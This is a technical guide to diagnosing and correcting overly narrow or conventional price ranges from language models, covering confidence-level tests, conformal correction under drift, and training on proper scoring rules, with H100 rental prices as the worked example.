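| Copying a published range | Endpoints that match a source | Search for both endpoints together |
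| Copying an example in the prompt | A width like the example's | Change or remove the example |

The range "$2 to $4" fits several rows, since both bounds are round, the upper is double the lower, and the range equals $3 plus or minus a third. Changing the unit can show whether rounding produced the factor of two. Suppose a model's information supports $2.10 to $3.30 per GPU, and the model rounds outward to whole dollars, giving "$2 to $4". For a server with eight GPUs, the same information supports $16.80 to $26.40. Rounding outward then gives "$16 to $27", a width ratio of 1.7. If the model instead gives "$16 to $32", the factor of two didn't come from rounding.

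Rounding can carry some information about uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and models express doubt, notes that speakers use round numbers partly for simplicity and partly to signal less commitment when they don't know the exact value. Listeners treat round numbers as approximate and a figure like 52 as precise. A model that learned this custom might write "$2 to $4" when it is unsure and "$2.65 to $2.85" when it isn't.

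However, a model may avoid round numbers rather than favor them. Ansari found that instruction-tuned models asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100 practically never chose a multiple of 10 below 100, while base models didn't avoid them. Stating a price is a different task, so the tester has to measure how often a model rounds in the ranges themselves.

### The same ranges at 60% and 95%

Bahaj and colleagues tested whether width responds to the requested confidence level. They collected 6,926 questions with numerical answers: 3,262 on company finances, 2,058 on medicine and 1,606 on general subjects. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave ranges at five levels from 60% to 95%, with five attempts at each. This is how often the ranges contained the right answer when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning:

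| Questions | Model | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Finance | GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5-turbo | 49.4% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| General | GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| General | GPT-4o-mini | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

A calibrated model's coverage would rise by 35 points from the 60% column to the 95% column. The largest rise was 4 points, and in the other five rows coverage fell slightly.

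Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on general questions from 68% to 80%, but coverage did not rise with the requested confidence level. It was 81% when the prompt requested 60% and 80% when it requested 95%, so the ranges were too wide at the 60% level and too narrow at the 95% level. Whether a tester calls such a model overprecise therefore depends on the level requested.

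Coverage on finance may be very low because the models didn't see the company reports that the original questions refer to. The published prompt contains only instructions and the question. The researchers also kept only answers without units, so a model could have answered in millions when the expected figure was in dollars.

The prompt may also have confused the models. A 90% range should leave 5% on each side, but the formula in the published prompt gives 55%. This could be a misprint. If the models did receive that formula, it contradicted the next sentence of the prompt, which gave the level correctly.

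Bahaj and colleagues also report practically no correlation (between −0.009 and 0.012) between the requested confidence level and the width. This adds little evidence, because they measured width in each answer's own units and the answers to the general questions ran up to 9.8 trillion, so a few enormous ranges outweigh all the others. Even if widths were proportional to the answers and a model widened every range by exactly the factor that a calibrated bell curve requires (2.3 between 60% and 95%), the correlation on the general questions would be at most about 0.014.

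The flat coverage is better evidence, except in finance, because a range that misses by a factor of a thousand will still miss when it is made 2.3 times as wide. The cleanest measure would be how much the width ratio changes when the same question is asked with a different level, but the study doesn't report this.

GPT-4o-mini's ranges for the same question shifted between attempts, so a single range left out some of the variation in the model's own answers. Bahaj and colleagues merged three ranges for the same question and confidence level into one that spanned them all, which raised average coverage from 68% to 76% on general questions and from 18% to 34% on finance. Averaging the bounds didn't help much. When the model saw three of its earlier ranges and proposed a new one, coverage on general questions fell to 59%.

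### Following knowledge but not the level

In an appendix, Bahaj and colleagues report that relative width did vary with the subject. They divided each range's width by its larger bound, ignoring minus signs, so "$2 to $4" scores 0.5. The finance ranges were the widest on this measure and the general ones the narrowest, the reverse of the order for coverage. The researchers conclude that the models had some awareness of what they didn't know but couldn't adjust their confidence on request.

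Both findings can be true because two things determine a calibrated width. For a bell curve on the log scale:

ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound) = 2 × z × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's uncertainty about this quantity, and z depends only on the requested level, being 0.84 for 60%, 1.28 for 80% and 1.96 for 95%. A model could vary s correctly from one quantity to another but use the same z at every level.

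A hypothetical model that always uses a z of 1 would give a width ratio of 1.22 for an easy quantity (s = 0.1) and 2.72 for a hard one (s = 0.5), whatever level is requested. If the values of s are right, coverage would be 68% at every requested level. The widths would then correctly show which quantity the model knows less about, but a range labeled "95%" would not have 95% coverage. The knowledge reading would therefore be right about differences between quantities, while the convention reading would be right about how much probability a range contains.

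The appendix is only weak evidence that real models do this. Financial figures such as yearly changes can be negative, and a range that includes zero can score up to 2 on this measure, compared with at most 1 for a range of positive numbers. Finance ranges could therefore look wider just because the figures can be negative. The prompt also told the models to give wider ranges when they were less sure, so they may not do it without being told.

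Newer models respond somewhat to the confidence level. The models Qin and Andriushchenko tested widened their ranges at higher levels, whereas coverage stayed flat for the small models Epstein and colleagues studied.

### People ignore the level too

*When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people's ranges were about as wide at low confidence levels as at high ones. People's own confidence in a "90%" range could be 50% or less, and the ranges contained the truth even less often. Because the widths were similar, overconfidence was severe for 90% ranges and milder for 50% ranges.

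Professional experience doesn't seem to solve this. For *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen paid 62 software developers to estimate the work needed for a program that recommends running shoes, randomly assigning them to give either 98% or 80% ranges. The median width was 44% of the estimated effort for the 98% ranges and 40% for the 80% ranges. Based on errors in past projects, the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ones. Jørgensen thinks it more likely that the developers ignored the confidence level than that they were overconfident.

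Yaniv and Foster proposed in 1995 that people trade off being accurate against being informative, which could explain the narrowness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of their earlier experiments, in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Although they knew the right answer was 159, 90% preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", the only range that contained it.

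In one study in the 1997 paper, 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. In another, 44 students chose from preset widths, answering as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The 95% ranges weren't significantly wider than these casual ones. The median person would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide for them to contain the truth 95% of the time.

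Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an informative estimate immediately but can reward accuracy only once they learn the truth. Something similar could happen in post-training when people rate a model's answers. A rater sees at once that "$2.50 to $3" is more informative than "$1 to $8", but has to look up the rent to check whether it is correct. This is a conjecture, and the human experiments don't test it.

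### Changing the level, the wording and the persona

In the *level test*, the model gives a range for the same price at 50%, 80% and 95% confidence, each in a new conversation. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, a width ratio of 2 at 80% should become about 1.4 at 50% and 2.9 at 95%. If all three ratios are 2, the confidence level had no effect on the width. Correct widening doesn't prove that the model estimated its error, because it could have applied the right multiplier to a conventional width.

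Models can also give flat answers in the reverse task. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", for the chance that the next one would fall within given limits. GPT-4 tended to choose the same phrase even as the confidence level behind the question increased. Newer models may do better.

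The *wording test* changes the phrasing while keeping the price, date, unit and confidence level fixed. In Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments, people gave wider ranges when asked for improbably low and high values, or when asked separately about "more than" and "less than". So a tester could ask for a 90% range in one conversation and, in another, for a price the rent has only a 5% chance of being below and a price it has only a 5% chance of being above. Both requests have the same correct answer. If a model answers "$2 to $4" to the first and "$1.20 to $6" to the second, much of the width is due to the phrasing.

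Recent models' answers still depend on the format of the question. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for the probability that a statement about an everyday scene was true. When the prompt requested five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The answers were probabilities, so the size of the effect on ranges is unknown.

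The new wording must not change the evidence. In the same study, most set-ups changed their probabilities less when new information began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something learned, which is sensible because hearsay is weaker evidence. Similarly, adding "prices have been volatile lately" to a question about rent should widen the range.

The *persona test* gives the model a role, such as a cautious auditor or a confident salesperson, and always asks for a 90% range. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* gives a reason to expect the role to affect the range. It argues that chat training makes models write like an ideal expert who is never confused. Part of the problem is that the people who write training examples can check whether an answer is true more easily than whether the model knew it. If the auditor's range is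 "$1.50 to $5" and the salesperson's is "$2.60 to $3", with the same median, the role determined the width. If the median also changes, the role may have changed which information the model used.

### A price that moves and a fact that doesn't

A tester can ask a model for a 90% range for a quantity that changes from week to week, such as the rental price of an H100, and for one that is fixed, such as the memory capacity of the chip's 80-gigabyte version. If the model answers "$2.40 to $3.60" and "64 to 96 gigabytes", it is probably applying plus or minus 20% to everything.

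This pair alone is too easy, because the memory is printed on every specification sheet. The tester should add a quantity that is fixed but poorly documented, such as the compute used to train an older model whose developer never disclosed it. Here are the width ratios of three invented models:

| Quantity | Model T | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 memory (fixed, well documented) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
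| Compute for an older model (fixed, poorly documented) | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| H100 rent today (moving) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 |

Model U uses the same width for everything. Model V passes the simple comparison of rent and memory, but it apparently sets the upper bound at twice the lower whenever it lacks the exact figure. Only Model T gives a wider range for the undisclosed compute than for the rent. The test compares only widths, so the true value of the poorly documented quantity needn't be known.

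### Endpoints that match a source

If a model's endpoints match a published range, it may have copied them. A match is stronger evidence of copying when the numbers are unusual. Suppose a model that copies would reproduce the published endpoints 80% of the time. If the published range is "$2 to $3", a model that didn't copy might still give those endpoints 10% of the time, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of copying. If the range is "$2.15 to $2.85", that model might match it by chance only 0.1% of the time, which raises the ratio to 800.

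The tester should also change a detail of the question so that the published range no longer covers it. If the source describes one-year contracts and the model gives the same endpoints for on-demand rental, it probably repeated the numbers regardless of what they measure. A copied range may still be accurate, but its width comes from the source.

Models can also take numbers from the prompt. Bahaj and colleagues added hints containing a random range that was near the right answer but didn't always include it. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on finance questions rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%, depending on the hint's phrasing. "I vaguely remember the answer is" raised it slightly more than "The textbook shows that answer is", so the model didn't seem to give the more authoritative source more weight. On general questions, where the model did better to begin with, the hints left coverage about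 the same or lowered it by up to 4 points.

Because those hints were close to the truth, the researchers recommend using more distant ones. To test width in particular, a tester could add an example about an unrelated product, with a range of "$95 to $105" in one conversation and "$50 to $200" in another. Neither example contains information about GPU rents. If the range for the H100 is wider after the second example, the model copied the example's width.

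### Splitting the variance of the widths

The tests above can be combined into one calculation. A tester picks 40 quantities that differ in difficulty, writes each question in five ways, and asks for a 90% range every time. This produces 200 values of the log width, ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound). Their variance has three parts:

total variance = variance between the quantities' averages + variance between the wordings' averages + remainder

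The remainder contains random variation and any wording that affects only some quantities. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Between quantities | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Between wordings | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Remainder | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The part between quantities needs a correction. Even if every quantity had the same underlying width, averages of five noisy answers would differ a little. If widths were pure noise, this part would make up about 20% of the total. With 40 quantities and five wordings, noise adds about a quarter of the remainder to it:

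Model G: (0.32 − 0.08 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.42 = 71%

Model H: (0.02 − 0.04 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.12 = 8%

A corrected share above half would count against the style reading, because the quantity would explain more of the width than wording and noise together. A share below about a fifth would support the style reading, and anything in between would be inconclusive. These cutoffs are a judgement. The share is also uncertain with only 40 quantities, so the tester should resample whole quantities to get a margin of error.

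The total variance also matters, because a model that always doubles its lower bound has a variance of zero and therefore no share to calculate, even though it is the purest case of habit. The wordings need to differ in substance, because five near-identical sentences would make almost any model look like G. The tester should therefore choose the wordings in advance and include at least one change of format.

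A high share doesn't rule out habit completely. A model could have learned to write plus or minus 10% for company revenues and a factor of ten for training compute only because people write about them that way. Its widths would then differ between quantities even though it hadn't estimated its own error.

### When a conventional width still informs

A defender of such a model could reply that the source of a range's width doesn't matter if the ranges are wider where the errors are larger. If revenues are easier to estimate than training compute, a reader learns something from a convention of giving revenues narrower ranges.

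Research on people gives this reply some support. In Yaniv and Foster's study with preset widths, people answered questions about dates by choosing units such as a decade or a century. These units are set by convention, but people chose among them according to what they knew. Their answers on the finest scale were right 56% of the time, whereas they would have been right about 5% of the time if they had used that scale for every question.

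Yaniv and Foster also found correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between width and error, and suggest reading a range as a forecast of the error's size. Those correlations probably overstate the link, because the researchers compared widths and errors in each question's own units. A question about a mountain's height in feet will usually have both a larger width and a larger error than one about a date in years, so even a person who always gave plus or minus 10% could produce a high correlation.

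Relative widths and errors avoid this problem. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken divide the width of the range by the best estimate, and divide the difference between the estimate and the true value by the smaller of the two. An estimate three times too high and one three times too low then both have a relative error of 2. If ranges are based on knowledge of each task, narrower ranges should have smaller errors. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that a weak correlation between width and error can also mean that all the tasks were about equally uncertain, which is another reason to choose quantities of varied difficulty.

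The reply is weakest for the hardest questions. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even though they could make their answers as coarse as they liked. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between an unreliable answer and a useless one. If models do the same, their ranges will widen with difficulty but stop widening on the hardest questions, where a buyer most needs a warning. A tester can check for this by comparing widths with errors separately for the hardest third of the quantities, and by letting the model answer that it can't give a useful range.

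## Correcting a range and deciding how far to rely on it

A tester who finds that a model's ranges are too narrow can use past misses to widen the next range. *Split conformal correction* does this using only the ranges and the true values, so it works even on models whose developers withhold token probabilities.

### Widening a range by a ranked miss

The tester collects the model's 90% ranges for questions with known answers and measures how far each range missed:

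miss = the larger of ln(lower bound ÷ true value) and ln(true value ÷ upper bound)

The miss is positive if the true value lies outside the range and negative if it lies inside. For the range "$1.50 to $2.00", the miss is 0.16 when the price is $2.35 and −0.13 when it is $1.70.

The tester then sorts the n misses from smallest to largest and picks the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 past ranges, this is the 18th. Suppose that 11 of the 19 ranges contained the true value, and the other eight missed by 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.47 and 0.90. The 18th smallest miss is 0.47. Since e^0.47 is about 1.6, a new range of "$2 to $4" becomes:

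lower bound: $2 ÷ 1.6 = $1.25

upper bound: $4 × 1.6 = $6.40

If the new question resembles the old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when the tester sorts it in with the other 19. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 0.47, and if it is no larger, the corrected range contains the true value. This argument doesn't assume a bell curve or a sensible model. If the 18th smallest miss is negative, the correction makes the range narrower.

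Correcting ranges to 90% coverage takes at least 9 past ranges, and correcting them to 99% takes at least 99. With only 19, coverage averages 90% across all the sets the tester might have collected, but for any one set it is typically 6 or 7 points away from 90%, and about one time in 12 it is below 80%. With 100, the typical distance falls to 3 points. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which built such ranges around ratings given by AI models, likewise found that coverage rose and became steadier as the set of past ratings grew.

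On FermiEval, the correction brought the coverage of all three main models close to the nominal level. Epstein and colleagues report that it lowered the average interval score by about 25% at the 90% level and 28% at the 95% level. For the 99% level, they report a reduction of 54% in their abstract and 59% in their results section. The 59% figure matches the average over the three models in the published scores. The reduction for GPT-4o-mini alone was 54%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure. The reduction is largest at the 99% level, where the interval score penalizes each miss most heavily.

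The correction widens every range by the same factor. If a model always gives ranges with a width ratio of 2, every corrected range in the example has a ratio of about 5.1, whether the price is well documented or obscure. The tester can calculate separate corrections for slow-moving and fast-moving prices, but needs at least nine past ranges in each group.

### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The argument about 20 positions assumes that the questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so any of the 20 could equally well have been the new one. But the new question always comes last, and if the model's information is getting older, the miss on that question will tend to be among the largest.

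In the invented example, the token price was $10 at the training cutoff and falls tenfold a year, while the model keeps answering "$5 to $15". Six months after the cutoff, the price is $3.16, which is below the range by 0.46 in natural log units. A correction of 0.47 lowers the bottom of the range to $3.12, just low enough to include the price. Three months later, the price is $1.78, and the bottom of the corrected range is almost 1.8 times as high.

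Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage can fall:

loss of coverage ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ (n + 1)

Here d₁ measures how much the joint probability distribution of the misses would change if the first past question and the new one swapped places, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. If every d is 0.2, the loss with 19 past ranges could be as much as 19 percentage points, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 71%. In practice nobody knows the values of d. A tester also can't use the formula to predict whether coverage will be above or below 90%, since it rises above 90% if the market becomes calmer.

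Changing the model's settings can break the guarantee too. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small models at one temperature and numerical precision, then used them at another. On a multiple-choice benchmark with a 90% target, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched and 63.9% when they didn't, with a low of 50.8% for the worst mismatch. Their method relied on token probabilities, which temperature changes directly, so coverage may fall less for ranges that a model writes out. It is still safest to calculate a new correction whenever the model version, prompt or settings change.

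### Giving recent misses more weight

Barber and colleagues also propose giving each past miss a weight that shrinks with the question's age. The method gives the new question a weight of 1 and treats its unknown miss as infinitely large. It then adds up the weights in order from the smallest miss to the largest, and the correction is the miss at which the sum first reaches 90% of the total weight.

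Weighting has a price when data is scarce. Suppose the 19 past ranges came at a rate of one a month:

| Weights | Share of the total held by the 19 past misses | Correction | "$2 to $4" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 0.47 | $1.25 to $6.40 |
| 5% lower for each month of age | 92% | 0.90 (the largest miss) | $0.81 to $9.84 |
| 10% lower for each month of age | 89% | Infinite | No usable range |

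In the last row, collecting several prices each month would help, but adding older months wouldn't, because their weights are too small for the total ever to reach 90%.

On records of electricity use in Australia, the unweighted method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method's stayed close to 90%. But the tester has to fix the weights in advance, because the proof doesn't hold if the tester chooses them after seeing which ones give good coverage.

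Other methods give more weight to past questions that resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meaning of the prompts, and it improved coverage when the mix of subjects changed. It doesn't address drift, because a question like "What does an H100 cost per hour?" reads almost the same in March and in December even though the answer has changed.

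### Adjusting the level after every outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, makes no assumption about how the data changes. It raises the level it aims for after a miss and lowers it after a hit. Write a for the share of true values that the next range may miss, starting at 0.1:

new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − e)

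Here e is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the *step size*. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. A miss then raises the target from 90% to 90.45%, and nine hits bring it back. Whatever happens to prices, the share of misses over T outcomes differs from 10% by at most:

(0.9 + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

With a γ of 0.005, this limit is 181 ÷ T. Guaranteeing coverage within 5 points of 90% takes 3,620 outcomes, or about ten years of daily prices. A γ of 0.05 cuts that to 380 days, but three misses in a row at the start would push the target above 100%, making the next range infinite. These are worst cases, and coverage can settle much sooner if the starting level is about right.

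Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over any two-year period varied no more than it would by chance.

The method needs a steady stream of outcomes. The daily H100 price series can supply one, but a forecast six months ahead gives no feedback for six months, and the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency never gives any. The guarantee is also only an average over the whole stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A method could reach 90% coverage with ranges that contain the price in every calm month but miss it in most of the months when prices jump, the months a buyer worries about.

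All these corrections change a range's width but leave it centred on the old price. If the model's information is out of date, it is better to move the range first.

### Supplying current data

The simplest way to move a range is to put a recent figure in the prompt, or to let the model search for one. The figure has to be current, because models often follow outdated documents even when they would have answered correctly without them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as a treatment that guidelines once recommended and later withdrew. They then showed models a document stating the old position and counted how many correct answers became wrong:

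| Model and prompt | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Llama, document only | 30% |
| Qwen, document only | 37% |
| Llama, told to follow the document | 66% |
| Qwen, told to follow the document | 75% |

Outdated documents mislead more capable models too. One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. When the document was up to date, the four open models in the main comparison followed it in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use a good source but are poor at rejecting an old one.

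Putting a date on the document helped little. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, and the models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old position had stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Sorting search results to favour newer documents reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but could increase them when the dates were wrong.

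These questions were about rules and recommendations, which stop applying on a definite day, whereas an old price remains useful evidence after the price changes. The danger may also be greater for prices, since a model asked about a date after its training cutoff has no correct answer of its own to compare with the document. Instead of telling the model to use the figure, a buyer who has only a September price could more safely write, "This was the price on 7 September and it may have changed since. Estimate the price on 4 December."

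Looking everything up takes time, so it makes sense to start with what changes most often. In a simulation by Elbadry and colleagues where only 20% of the answers could be checked, starting with the facts that had changed most often in the past found 49% of the outdated answers. A probe that reads a model's activations found 63%, but few buyers could run it.

Current data doesn't remove the need for a correction, since the ranges in *QuantSightBench* were too narrow even with search.

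### Widening with elapsed time

When no current figure exists, a buyer can use past prices to estimate how wide the range should be. If the model's knowledge ended nine months ago, the buyer can calculate the ratio of the ending price to the starting price for each past nine-month period, then take the 5th and 95th percentiles of those ratios. Multiplying the last known price by each percentile gives a range that allows for both trend and volatility. Four years of prices contain only five nine-month periods that don't overlap, so the list of ratios holds less independent evidence than its length suggests.

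A tester can also adjust a conformal correction for time. Suppose that 90% of true values were within a factor of e^0.30, or 1.35, of the model's median six months after the cutoff. The new question comes at 18 months, three times as long. If prices move at random, the distance grows with the square root of time:

0.30 × √3 = 0.52, a factor of 1.7 on each side of the median

If most of the error comes from a wrong trend, the distance grows in proportion to time:

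0.30 × 3 = 0.90, a factor of 2.5 on each side

The right figure is probably in between. This method uses only the model's median and ignores the stated width, which loses nothing if the model gives similar widths regardless of its uncertainty. If the price has a known trend, the buyer should first adjust the median for it.

### Training on proper scores

A developer can try to correct a model's ranges in training by rewarding well-calibrated answers, but the result depends heavily on the choice of reward. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, give an example in which the true value is 5 and a model's three answers are 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error scores each answer separately and penalizes 8 the most, so training pushes the answers together and removes their spread.

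Park and colleagues instead score the answers as a set, using the CRPS, and reward each answer by how much worse the set would score without it:

| Answer | Squared error | Improvement in the set's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.36 |

The answer of 8 now gets as much credit as the answer of 4 because it is the only one above the true value. The answer of 3 adds little to a set that already contains 4.

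They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the speed and memory use of computer programs and three properties of molecules. Across five datasets, the coverage of 90% ranges was off by an average of 3 points with the new reward, compared with 15 points after ordinary training on example answers and 42 points with the squared-error reward. All three figures come after the same statistical adjustment of the spread, so the adjustment alone doesn't explain the new reward's better result. However, the ranges came from 32 repeated answers rather than being stated by the model.

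Prices are the subject of Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*. They replaced the part of a 7-billion-parameter model that writes text with one that outputs 200 percentiles, and trained it on listings for Amazon products, used cars and boats. Their training penalty for a percentile q, where τ is 0.05 for the 5th percentile, is:

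penalty = τ × (y − q) if the true price y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

The interval score of a 90% range is exactly 20 times the sum of the penalties for the 5th and 95th percentiles, so this training rewards what the tester measures. For Amazon products, the median was off by 16.9% on average, compared with 20.8% for a version trained to give only one number. The ranges were narrower for standardised products and wider for items whose prices vary more, as the knowledge reading requires. But the listings came from fixed datasets, which can't show whether the widths would remain appropriate as the market changed.

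Results for probabilities are similar. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained on any of several proper scores were better calibrated than the original model on 965 new questions. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the log interval score as a reward for numerical forecasts, though they didn't try it. Nobody seems to have trained a model this way on quantities that drift. To learn how much to widen its ranges, the model would need practice questions dated well after its main training data ended.

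It is also unclear how much benefit training adds to a low-compute correction applied afterwards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparing the two with the same model, data and computing budget. Someone who rents access to a model can usually apply only the correction.

### Choosing a remedy

The table below matches patterns in the test results to remedies. A tester who finds several patterns should correct the range's location before its width. Otherwise, misses caused by old prices will make the width correction too large.

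| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses mostly on the side the price has moved towards | Staleness, if the change was predictable | Does the range fit the price at the training cutoff? | Supply a current figure, or move the range along the trend |
| Too many misses, split evenly above and below | Overprecision | Look for unit errors | Conformal correction |
| Width ratio about the same for every quantity | Convention | Add a fixed but poorly documented quantity | Ignore the width and use past errors, grouped by type of quantity |
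| Same width at 50%, 80% and 95% | Convention: the requested level has no effect | Repeat with different wording | Correct separately for the level needed |
| Stated range narrower than the sampled one | Overprecision: the stated range leaves out some of the variation | Repeat with paraphrases | Use the sampled range, then correct it |
| Stated range wider than the sampled one | Habitual caution, or tuning that made the answers too alike | Compare interval scores | Keep whichever range scores better |
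| Width doesn't grow with time since the cutoff | No allowance for drift | Ask about several dates | Widen by elapsed time |
| Endpoints match a published range | Copying | What does the source measure? | Use the source directly |
| Wider where errors are larger, with coverage near 90% | Knowledge | Check the hardest third separately | Use the range as it is |

Suppose a company needs 100,000 hours of H100 time next month and asks a model without search for a 90% range for the hourly price. The model's training data ended about a year ago, and it gives a range of $1.60 to $2.40.

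The company first asks the model for ranges on 19 computing prices from the past month, all of which the company can look up. Using recent prices keeps the time since the cutoff similar, though one market shock could affect many of them. Ten ranges contain the true price. In eight of the nine misses, the true price lies outside the range in the direction the price has moved, and most of the ranges contain last year's prices, so the first row of the table applies.

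The company repeats the test with each price from a month earlier in the prompt. Now 15 of the 19 ranges contain the true price, and the four misses split evenly. The location problem is mostly gone, but nearly every range has a width ratio of 1.3, for stable and volatile prices alike. That is the convention pattern, so the company splits the prices into ten slow-moving and nine fast-moving ones. With nine past ranges, the correction is the largest miss in the group, which is 0.16. These are the ranges for the H100 at each stage:

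| Method | Range | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | $1.60 to $2.40 | 1.5 |
| First answer, corrected (18th miss of 0.60) | $0.88 to $4.37 | 5.0 |
| With a recent price in the prompt | $2.60 to $3.40 | 1.3 |
| With a recent price, corrected on all 19 (18th miss of 0.10) | $2.35 to $3.76 | 1.6 |
| With a recent price, corrected on the nine fast-moving prices | $2.22 to $3.99 | 1.8 |

Correcting the first answer without moving it would have given a range too wide to budget on. The last range puts the bill between $222,000 and $399,000. If the model's median is $3.00, the company could budget $300,000 and keep $99,000 in reserve. It shouldn't assume that the chance of going over $399,000 is exactly 5%, because the correction is designed to give 90% coverage in total and doesn't split the remaining 10% evenly. The correction is also based on only nine past ranges and depends on next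 month's market resembling last month's.

### With one answer and no test set

Most people who read "$2 to $4 an hour" have no past ranges to learn from. Their best option is to look for a current published price for the same chip, contract and date, which they can use instead of the model's range.

If they don't, they can ask again in a new conversation, giving the unit, the date and a 90% level. *QuantSightBench* found that naming the level raised coverage by about 7 points. They can also ask for the price at the model's training cutoff. If the price is one that moves and the model gives the same answer for both dates, its range for today is probably out of date. Asking three times and keeping the lowest and highest bounds guards against one unusually narrow answer.

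Ranges with no stated confidence level contained the true value about two times in three in the same benchmark. If errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, converting such a range to a 90% range means multiplying its log width by about 1.7, so "$2 to $4" becomes about "$1.57 to $5.10". This rule of thumb comes from news questions answered with search, and it won't correct a range that is in the wrong place.

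The reader can then check whether the decision would be the same at $1.57 and at $5.10. If it would, the model's answer is good enough. If the project makes sense at $3 and loses money at $5, it is worth asking a few providers for quotes before signing anything.
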